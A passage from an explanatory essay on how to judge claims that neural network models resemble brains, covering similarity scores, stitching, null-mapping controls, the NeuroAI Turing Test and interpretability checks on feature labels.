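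They illustrate this with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time, although one runs on cogs and the other on a microchip. Someone who learned that the first clock needs winding would be wrong to conclude that the second does too. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

Guest and Martin also point out that researchers apply P → Q selectively. Anyone who accepts it must accept that a model that doesn't do what humans do won't correlate with them. Some image networks label a panda as a gibbon after the pixels change in ways people can't see. Researchers who find such a failure usually say that the network needs different training or a better design, and rarely conclude that it was never human-like.

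A shared mechanism (Q) predicts a high score (P) only if the score ignores the differences that the mechanism allows. In an earlier example, multiplying one unit's activity by 10 and dividing it by 10 in the next layer left the network's function intact but lowered CKA to 0.34.

### When agreement is evidence

Affirming the consequent is invalid as a deduction, but it can still be reasonable as a judgement of probability. Trpin (2024), in *Affirming the explanandum*, gives a Bayesian account of when inferring a hypothesis from the evidence it explains is justified. Bayes' rule shows what this depends on. If H is the hypothesis of a shared mechanism and E is a high similarity score, then

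odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

Suppose a researcher is 20% confident in a hypothesis H, which predicts a high score with probability 0.9. If models with other mechanisms would also score highly with probability 0.8, a high score raises the researcher's confidence only to 22%. If that probability is 0.1 instead, confidence rises to 69%. Nine networks with between 8 and 201 layers all predicted human IT well after training and fitting, which suggests that many published scores are closer to the first case.

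Guest and Martin answer that inference to the best explanation has the same form as affirming the consequent, and that it works only when there are good explanations to choose from, which this field may not have yet. They add that probabilistic inference faces the same constraint, since its premises must also fit the world. This doesn't defeat the Bayesian reply, but the reply requires someone to say what the rival mechanisms are and how well they would score, and a study of a single model can't supply that.

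Mayo (2026), in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, discusses a related standard that Jeffrey Bowers and co-workers had applied to this field. By this standard, data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of exposing the claim as false. In one of their examples, people and networks learn categories that depend on how an object's parts are arranged, such as whether one part is above another. The networks seem to do as well as people until the experimenters swap the positions of the parts. People then change their answer, but the networks don't.

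In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers describes Centaur, a model that predicted human behaviour better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 psychology experiments. These comparisons all used held-out data from the original experiments. When Bowers and co-workers changed the materials in a memory test, Centaur could often recall 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven. *Nature* declined to publish their critique, partly because Centaur's creators had acknowledged that it was not a theory. That is a fair defence of Centaur as a predictor, but it also means that the 159 successes are weak evidence about how people remember digits.

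### Evidence for a claim of correlation

Testing a model on held-out stimuli guards against fitting noise, but it doesn't remove confounds. If most aeroplanes appear against the sky in the photographs used for fitting, they will in the held-out photographs too. Researchers need test stimuli in which the confounded features vary separately. To separate shape from surface texture, for example, they could use cat shapes and elephant shapes, each with cat fur and with elephant skin. If a model predicts a brain region because both respond to shape, its predictions should hold for all four combinations. This design also guards against the mimic effect, in which systems that use different features have similar distance tables.

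Interpreting the result also requires considering what the brain region itself encodes. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) objects to Malhotra and Bowers's background experiment because IT is known to encode more than an object's category. The disagreement looks resolvable. The monkeys had seen the same objects on different backgrounds, so researchers could check whether changing the background alters the model's predictions in the same way as it alters the monkeys' responses.

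A score also needs a noise ceiling, and Feather and colleagues include noise in the fitted map's predictions, which simpler ceilings omit. The map depends on which half of the recordings researchers use to fit it, so its predictions are not perfectly reliable either. In an earlier example, neural recordings with a reliability of 0.64 gave a ceiling of 0.8, which corrected a raw correlation of 0.6 to 0.75. If the map's predictions have a reliability of 0.81, the ceiling falls to √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72 and the corrected score rises to 0.83. Studies that use different corrections can therefore report different scores for equally good models.

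The model should be compared with an untrained copy of itself, simple measurements such as brightness and edges, and a trained network that relies on a different feature. Before ranking these candidates, researchers can check whether their data could tell them apart, as Avitan and Golan did for human judgements. The check is to generate artificial recordings from each candidate, with realistic noise and the study's own number of stimuli, and see how often the analysis identifies the true source. If it does so only half the time, a narrow win on the real recordings means little.

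### Evidence for a claim of stitchability

A successful stitch is weak evidence of similarity unless researchers restrict the stitching layer. One sensible limit is to allow only the simplest kind of map that can stitch together two copies of the receiver trained from different random starts. If a new donor needs a more flexible map, the map may be performing some of the receiver's computation. The map should also work on categories that were not used to fit it, as the one in Sexton and Love's experiment did.

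Two models should pass the stitching test in both directions. With a brain, researchers can usually test only the direction from brain to model, so they can conclude that a region's recorded activity is enough for a certain readout to do a certain task, but not that the region and the model layer are interchangeable.

Some test stimuli should have a likely spurious cue that points to a different answer from the right cue. The networks that had learned colour and shape stitched together well because every digit in the test had its own colour. A better test would show a 3 on the colour that normally goes with 7. If the stitched network outputs "7", the stitch is passing on colour. For brain recordings, an equivalent stimulus might be a picture of an aeroplane in front of trees.

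Another check is whether the stitched network and the receiver make the same mistakes more often than chance would produce. Suppose each is right about 90% of photographs and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will match in this respect on 82% by chance alone. A useful score is therefore

error agreement = (observed share − chance share) / (1 − chance share).

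If the two systems are both right or both wrong on 91% of photographs, and independent mistakes would produce 82% agreement, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. The score is 0 when their mistakes are independent and 1 when they fail on exactly the same photographs. Researchers should also compare the wrong answers themselves, since two systems can mislabel the same photograph of a wolf in different ways.

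### A study of deliberately wrong mappings

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) tested how well common criteria reject mappings that are known to be wrong. For each of four pairs of layers from Pythia, a family of language models, the study fitted a linear map W from one model's activity to the other's, using 120 text passages for fitting and another 120 for testing. It then made five wrong versions of each map, for example by shuffling how activity patterns were paired or by randomly rotating W's output.

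The descriptive test accepted a mapping if either the variance explained on held-out text (R²) or linear CKA was above 0.5. The intervention test asked whether the mapping carried over the effects of a change:

1. Change the first model's activity at one position in a text, using a difference taken from another text.
2. Pass the same difference through W and add the result to the second model's activity at that position.
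3. Measure how each model's predictions of the next token shift.
4. Repeat this 480 times for each pair of layers, and accept the mapping if the median correlation between the two models' shifts is above 0.2.

The table gives medians over the four pairs.

| Mapping | Held-out R² | CKA | Correlation between shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Fitted to shuffled pairings | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
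| Genuine map, randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Random target activity with the same covariance | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Fitted on separate text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Second model given random weights | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Of the 20 wrong mappings, 12 passed the descriptive test and none passed the intervention test. All four genuine mappings passed both. In a repeat of the experiment with three pairs of layers from ESM-2, a family of models trained on protein sequences, 12 of 15 wrong mappings passed the descriptive test and none passed the intervention test. Every genuine mapping passed the intervention test.

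CKA caused nearly all the mistakes. It compares two sets of activity without using W, so rotating W can't change it. CKA therefore can't support a claim about a particular mapping, which it wasn't designed to do. Held-out prediction did much better. R² alone would have accepted only 2 of the 20 wrong mappings between language models and none of the 15 between protein models. But at the same threshold, it would also have rejected at least two of the three genuine protein mappings, whose median R² was 0.47.

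The researchers chose the set of wrong mappings themselves, replacing an earlier set they judged too easy to reject. The models were small, with at most 410 million parameters, and the two models in each pair had the same vocabulary, which the test needs to compare their outputs. The test also requires writing activity into both systems, which isn't yet possible at this precision in a brain. A weaker version would change one feature of a photograph and check whether the mapping predicts the resulting change in brain activity. That would test the mapping's predictions, but not whether the brain uses the activity.

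### Evidence for a claim of learned compatibility

To claim learned compatibility, researchers need a learning curve for the donor's code and for each of the earlier baselines: raw input, random features and a scrambled copy of the code. They should choose the performance threshold in advance, because the curves can cross and a threshold chosen afterwards could make either the donor's code or a baseline look better.

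These baselines can show that the donor's code is easy to learn from, but a claim about two particular systems needs more evidence. Suppose one receiver needs 300 examples with donor A's code and 900 with donor B's. Donor A's code may be better organised for any learner. If a second receiver needs 900 examples with donor A's code and 300 with donor B's, this explanation fails, because neither code is easier for every learner. A study with two donors and two receivers is therefore much more informative than a study with one of each.

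### Other brains as the standard

A similarity score of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two brains are to each other. Thobani and colleagues therefore compare models with brains using the strictest maps that work well between two brains, which they call the inter-animal transform class.

They first looked for this class in a population of artificial networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Linear regression between corresponding layers was only moderately accurate. The cause was the activation function, which each unit applies to its summed input. The networks' summed inputs were close to linearly related, but the function bent this relation. Thobani and colleagues therefore undid the function, fitted a linear map, and applied the function again:

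predicted activity = φ(W φ⁻¹(x)), where φ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ).

This was almost as accurate as a flexible seven-layer network trained on a million activity patterns, and better at telling layers apart. To measure that ability, they compared a, the average dissimilarity between the same layer in different networks, with b, the average dissimilarity between different layers:

specificity = (b − a) / max(a, b).

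Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, so specificity is 0.75. A map that is too strict makes even corresponding layers look different, so a might rise to 0.7 and specificity would fall to about 0.13. This explains why matching individual units, the strictest method in the study, was worse than linear regression at distinguishing layers. A map that is too flexible makes different layers look alike, so b falls.

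The same method was also the least accurate in recordings from 31 mice. Linear regression did better, and adding an approximate correction for the activation function improved the results further. In fMRI data from people, linear regression was the best candidate and the correction made no noticeable difference, perhaps because each voxel combines the activity of so many neurons.

Fitting in both directions also changed the comparison between models. When Thobani and colleagues predicted human brain activity from several networks, the networks scored similarly. When they predicted the networks' units from brain activity, the scores were much further apart, and a network whose units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex did better. The second direction can reveal features that a model has and the brain lacks, but it also lowers a model's score for features that the brain has and the recording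 missed. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that recording only some of the neurons may affect this direction. A model may also score well in it because its units vary in simpler ways and are easier to predict. Thobani and colleagues compared a handful of known methods instead of searching all possible maps, so the true class of maps may be stricter than the ones they found.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

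Feather and colleagues turn the comparison with other brains into a pass mark. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. The NeuroAI Turing Test also requires that the model's internal activity differ from a brain's no more than one brain's differs from another's. Researchers choose a measure M and calculate two sets of distances:

Δ_organism = { M(X_i, X_j) } for every pair of individuals i and j,

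Δ_model = { M(X_m, X_i) } for the model m and every individual i.

The model passes if a statistical test can't distinguish the two sets of distances and the model's distances aren't systematically larger. A model of a single brain area can be tested on that area alone, but a model of a whole organism must also match the organism's behaviour.

By this standard, some models are closer to the brain than they appear from their noise-corrected scores. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the consistency between individuals on common recordings from macaque IT, on human fMRI responses to natural images, and in mouse visual cortex. Models fall far below that level in primate dorsomedial frontal cortex, and clear gaps remain for hearing and language. Feather and colleagues conclude that some popular vision benchmarks leave models little room to improve and that the field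 needs harder ones.

One objection is that the test is too lenient, because noisy or sparse recordings make brains look different from one another, which makes it easier for a model to pass. Feather and colleagues reply that this is a fault in the data, which researchers can detect by checking whether the consistency between animals rises with more neurons or stimuli. But the statistics make the problem worse, since failing to find a difference isn't evidence that there is none. With two monkeys, there are at most two distances between brains and two between the model and a brain. Even if both of the model's distances are larger, a one-sided rank test can't give a p-value below 1/6, so it can never reject a model at the usual 0.05 level. It would be safer to state in advance how much further a model may be from the brains than they are from each other, and require the data to rule out a larger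 gap.

A model can also be closer to each brain than the brains are to one another. Suppose individual brains vary independently around a common average, each at an expected squared distance of 1 from it. Two individuals are then an expected squared distance of 2 apart, but a model at the average is 1 from each. Feather and colleagues mention such an "average" brain as one reason models may exceed the standard. They suggest that models that explicitly account for individual differences should also vary from copy to copy as animals do.

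Critics of benchmarks also worry that researchers will optimise a score until it stops measuring what they care about. Feather and colleagues answer that their test isn't tied to one measure, and that scores on many brain datasets have levelled off or fallen. But a team that is free to choose its measure could report the one on which its model passes. Researchers could avoid this by naming their measures before they see the results.

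The brain-to-brain standard also can't correct for what a measure leaves out, such as the low-variance computations Lampinen and colleagues describe. It shows what counts as a high score, but researchers still need interventions to learn whether the score covers the activity that matters.

The same idea could apply to learned compatibility. Decoders such as MindEye2 can already adapt to a new person with little data. Researchers could treat a model as another participant, add noise to its activity, and measure how many photographs the decoder needs to work as well on the model's activity as on a new person's.

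### Matching the claim to the purpose

If the goal is to predict brain responses, linear predictivity on held-out stimuli is the right measure, whether or not the model works like the brain. The test stimuli should cover the range in which people will use the predictions. For example, a model meant for designing images that drive neurons beyond their normal range should be tested on such images. Feather and colleagues note that, for a brain–computer interface, matching the individual user may matter more than matching people in general.

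The claim that a model explains a brain mechanism needs the most evidence. Guest and Martin ask researchers to separate a system's functional role, such as telling the time, from the mechanism that carries it out, and to say which parts of the model stand for which parts of the brain. The hypothesis should also predict something that its rivals don't. For instance, if a model recognises objects through feedback from late layers to early ones, blocking that feedback should cause similar mistakes in the model and in an animal. Correlation helps researchers choose which hypotheses to test this way, and successful substitution shows that the needed information is available.

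When the practical aim is to move content between a brain and a model, stitchability or learned compatibility matters more than a shared mechanism. Someone who has lost the ability to speak needs a decoder that conveys the intended words, even if it works very differently from the brain. Stitchability is the relevant test if the receiver must stay fixed. If the receiver can be trained, learned compatibility is relevant, and the main question is how much recording time the user must provide. In both cases, the test should cover the distinctions the user needs, since a decoder that conveys the general topic may still lose the word "not".

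AI safety researchers have another reason to compare models with brains. If an AI system's concepts correspond to human ones, it may be easier to work out what the system believes and to give it the goals people intend. An overall similarity score is weak evidence of this correspondence, because a system could share most of its high-variance activity with the brain and still have a few important concepts with no human counterpart. Researchers need evidence about particular concepts, including evidence from cases where using the human concept and using a similar one would lead to different answers.

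*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows that a labelling method can reject meaningless features and still produce labels that fail a causal test. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split a language model's activity into thousands of features, and labelled each feature with the token that most distinctively followed when it was active. This criterion rejected all 16 meaningless features they tried. They then removed 405 of the labelled features one at a time. In 45% of cases, the removal harmed predictions of the labelled token more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% for similarly active features with other labels. Some of the remaining labels may still be right, because the removal test missed known effects in some models. The researchers also switched features on where they were normally inactive, and 30% of the labels had no support from either test.

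People could also be the receivers in a test of learned compatibility. Researchers could show them examples that do and don't activate a feature, and count how many examples people need before they can classify new ones correctly. As a baseline, other people would learn from examples sorted by a random direction in the model's activity. If people learn the feature much faster than the random direction, it is probably close to a concept they already have or can easily form. If they never learn it, the examples may have been poorly chosen, or the model may be using a distinction for which people don't already have a concept.
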